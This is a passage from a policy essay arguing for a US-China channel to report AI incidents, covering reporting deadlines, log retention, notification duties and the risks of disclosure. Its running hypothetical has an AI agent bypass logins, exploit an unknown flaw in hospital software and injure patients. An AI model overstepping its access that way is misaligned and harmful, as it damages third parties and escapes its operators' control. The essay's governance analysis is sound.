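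The accusation at hour 30 does more damage than it seems to, because Washington does not know what happened and its denial is sincere. When the truth emerges, few people in China will believe that the US government did not know, and an admission that would have looked honest on the first day will look like a retreat. Moscow's silence after Chernobyl similarly damaged its credibility.

American reporting laws would not ensure that this timetable was met. If the disruption injured nobody, the company might not have to report it to California. If it injured patients, the company would normally have 15 days to report it after discovering the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline also starts only once the company has determined that an incident occurred.

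The right-hand column is optimistic. OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach, though it didn't know what to look for. A developer given an address and a time could search far faster if it had kept its records. This is the strongest practical argument for letting the injured state ask questions, and for asking them before anyone is sure of the answers.

A harder problem is that the American official who receives the question must first find out whether the intrusion was a real intelligence operation. If it was, the official will stay silent or lie. If officials answer quickly whenever it was not, Beijing will learn to treat every slow reply as an admission. Intelligence agencies will see this at once and press for the same vague answer to every question, which would do nothing to reduce misattribution.

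One option is to use the channel only for positive statements. Either side could say "this was a company's model, it was an accident, and here is how to stop it", and neither would ever have to deny anything. Silence would reveal very little at first, but it would reveal more as accidents accumulated and each side saw how reliably the other admitted to them. The agencies would therefore probably have some reservations about this rule too.

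### How far the comparison with older accidents holds

Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, but an AI agent leaves traces only in computer logs, and the company that ran it holds the most informative ones. Carson Ezell and two colleagues argued in 2025 that investigating an incident with an AI agent requires records of its activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. An outside government has none of these. It can see what happened to its own computers but not why, and the company may routinely delete the records that would explain it. Requiring companies to keep such records for, say, a year would help a future investigation as much as any hotline.

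Governments have dealt with accidents at privately run sites before, including the Trail smelter, the Sandoz warehouse and the gold plant at Baia Mare. AI differs more in how easily a model can move between countries. Chinese companies in particular publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can then run anywhere. If a student in Brazil ran a Chinese model that wrecked a Canadian company's files, each of the three governments could reasonably say that another had the duty to notify. A workable rule would put the duty on the state where the model was running, since only that state can order someone to switch it off. The state where the developer is based could still help by explaining how the model behaves.

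An honest report may also reveal what a model can do. When a reactor melts down, neighbours learn that the design was bad, which embarrasses its owner but does not make anybody else stronger. If the United States reported that an AI agent had found and used an unknown flaw in common hospital software unaided, a rival would learn something about the state of American AI, and possibly about the flaw. The nearest precedent is the false nuclear alarm, which governments almost never reported to each other for a similar reason. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents lasted partly because it required so little disclosure on this point.

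AI accidents also resemble attacks more closely than fallout or cyanide spills did. An AI agent that bypasses a login does what a hacker does, and the only difference is what its makers intended. In the older cases the resemblance usually mattered for minutes or hours, as with Norway's research rocket in 1995, but it can stay unclear for months whether a break-in was deliberate. This is the best reason to make "could be mistaken for an attack" a trigger for notifying other governments, alongside the amount of harm. A small intrusion into a power company or a military supplier might warrant a notice even if it did no damage.

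### Whether sharing would arm a rival

Less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the channel, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Opponents of sharing can argue that, if he is right, a small gain in safety does not justify anything that helps Chinese developers or slows American ones. China has its own reasons for caution, since Chinese media had dismissed American warnings about AI as a tactic to hold China back.

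A government can send a first notice of an incident without explaining how the model was trained or why it behaved as it did, which limits the risk of giving away technology. The notice needs only the time, the affected systems and a way to stop the damage. The victim already has much of the evidence, because the intrusion happened on its own machines. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation could begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, although he warned that distrust could hinder even this. In Ding's nuclear cases, too, simple safety ideas were easier to share than complex devices.

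Software flaws are the exception, and the opponents have a strong point about them. As with China's rule on reporting flaws to the government, a notice that described a new flaw might help state hackers before hospitals elsewhere had fixed it. The two governments could agree to tell the software's maker first, as the NSA appears to have done with Microsoft in 2017, and to leave the flaw out of the notice until a fix exists. That would delay part of the warning, but the delay would do little harm in the hospital example, because the city mostly needs to know that the intruder has gone.

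Propaganda is a more realistic danger, as North Korea showed after the anthrax shipment to Osan, and a prompt report can bring penalties, as South Africa's did over Omicron. A government that confidentially admits an accident has to expect that a hostile government may publish the admission. But the accident in the hospital example was going to become public anyway, through a Chinese accusation on the second day if the United States had not admitted it by then. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that a fast admission makes a propaganda campaign much less effective. The argument for silence is stronger when nobody has noticed the incident. Reporting a near-miss that left no visible damage gives a rival propaganda material it would not otherwise have, and governments will probably keep most near-misses of this kind to themselves unless the meetings stay as private as the naval reviews did.

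Some critics might argue that a reporting channel would give spies an alibi. After a deliberate attack, a government could use the channel to claim that a company's model had run out of control. But it would have to name a company and produce some records, and the excuse would become less believable each time. The agreement should also leave every state free to accuse others, as Britain insisted about the UN directory, so that no state has to believe a notice it receives. A false alibi would still be hard to disprove the first time, particularly if the logs stayed in the accused country.

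Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, makes a different complaint in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Notices only help after something has gone wrong, he wrote, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He is right about the limits of a channel. The 1986 convention on notification, for example, did nothing to make a reactor safer. Rules for releases would do more, but they would be far harder to agree on. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. A channel requires very little of either side until that side has an accident, which is probably why the two governments could agree on one in a week.
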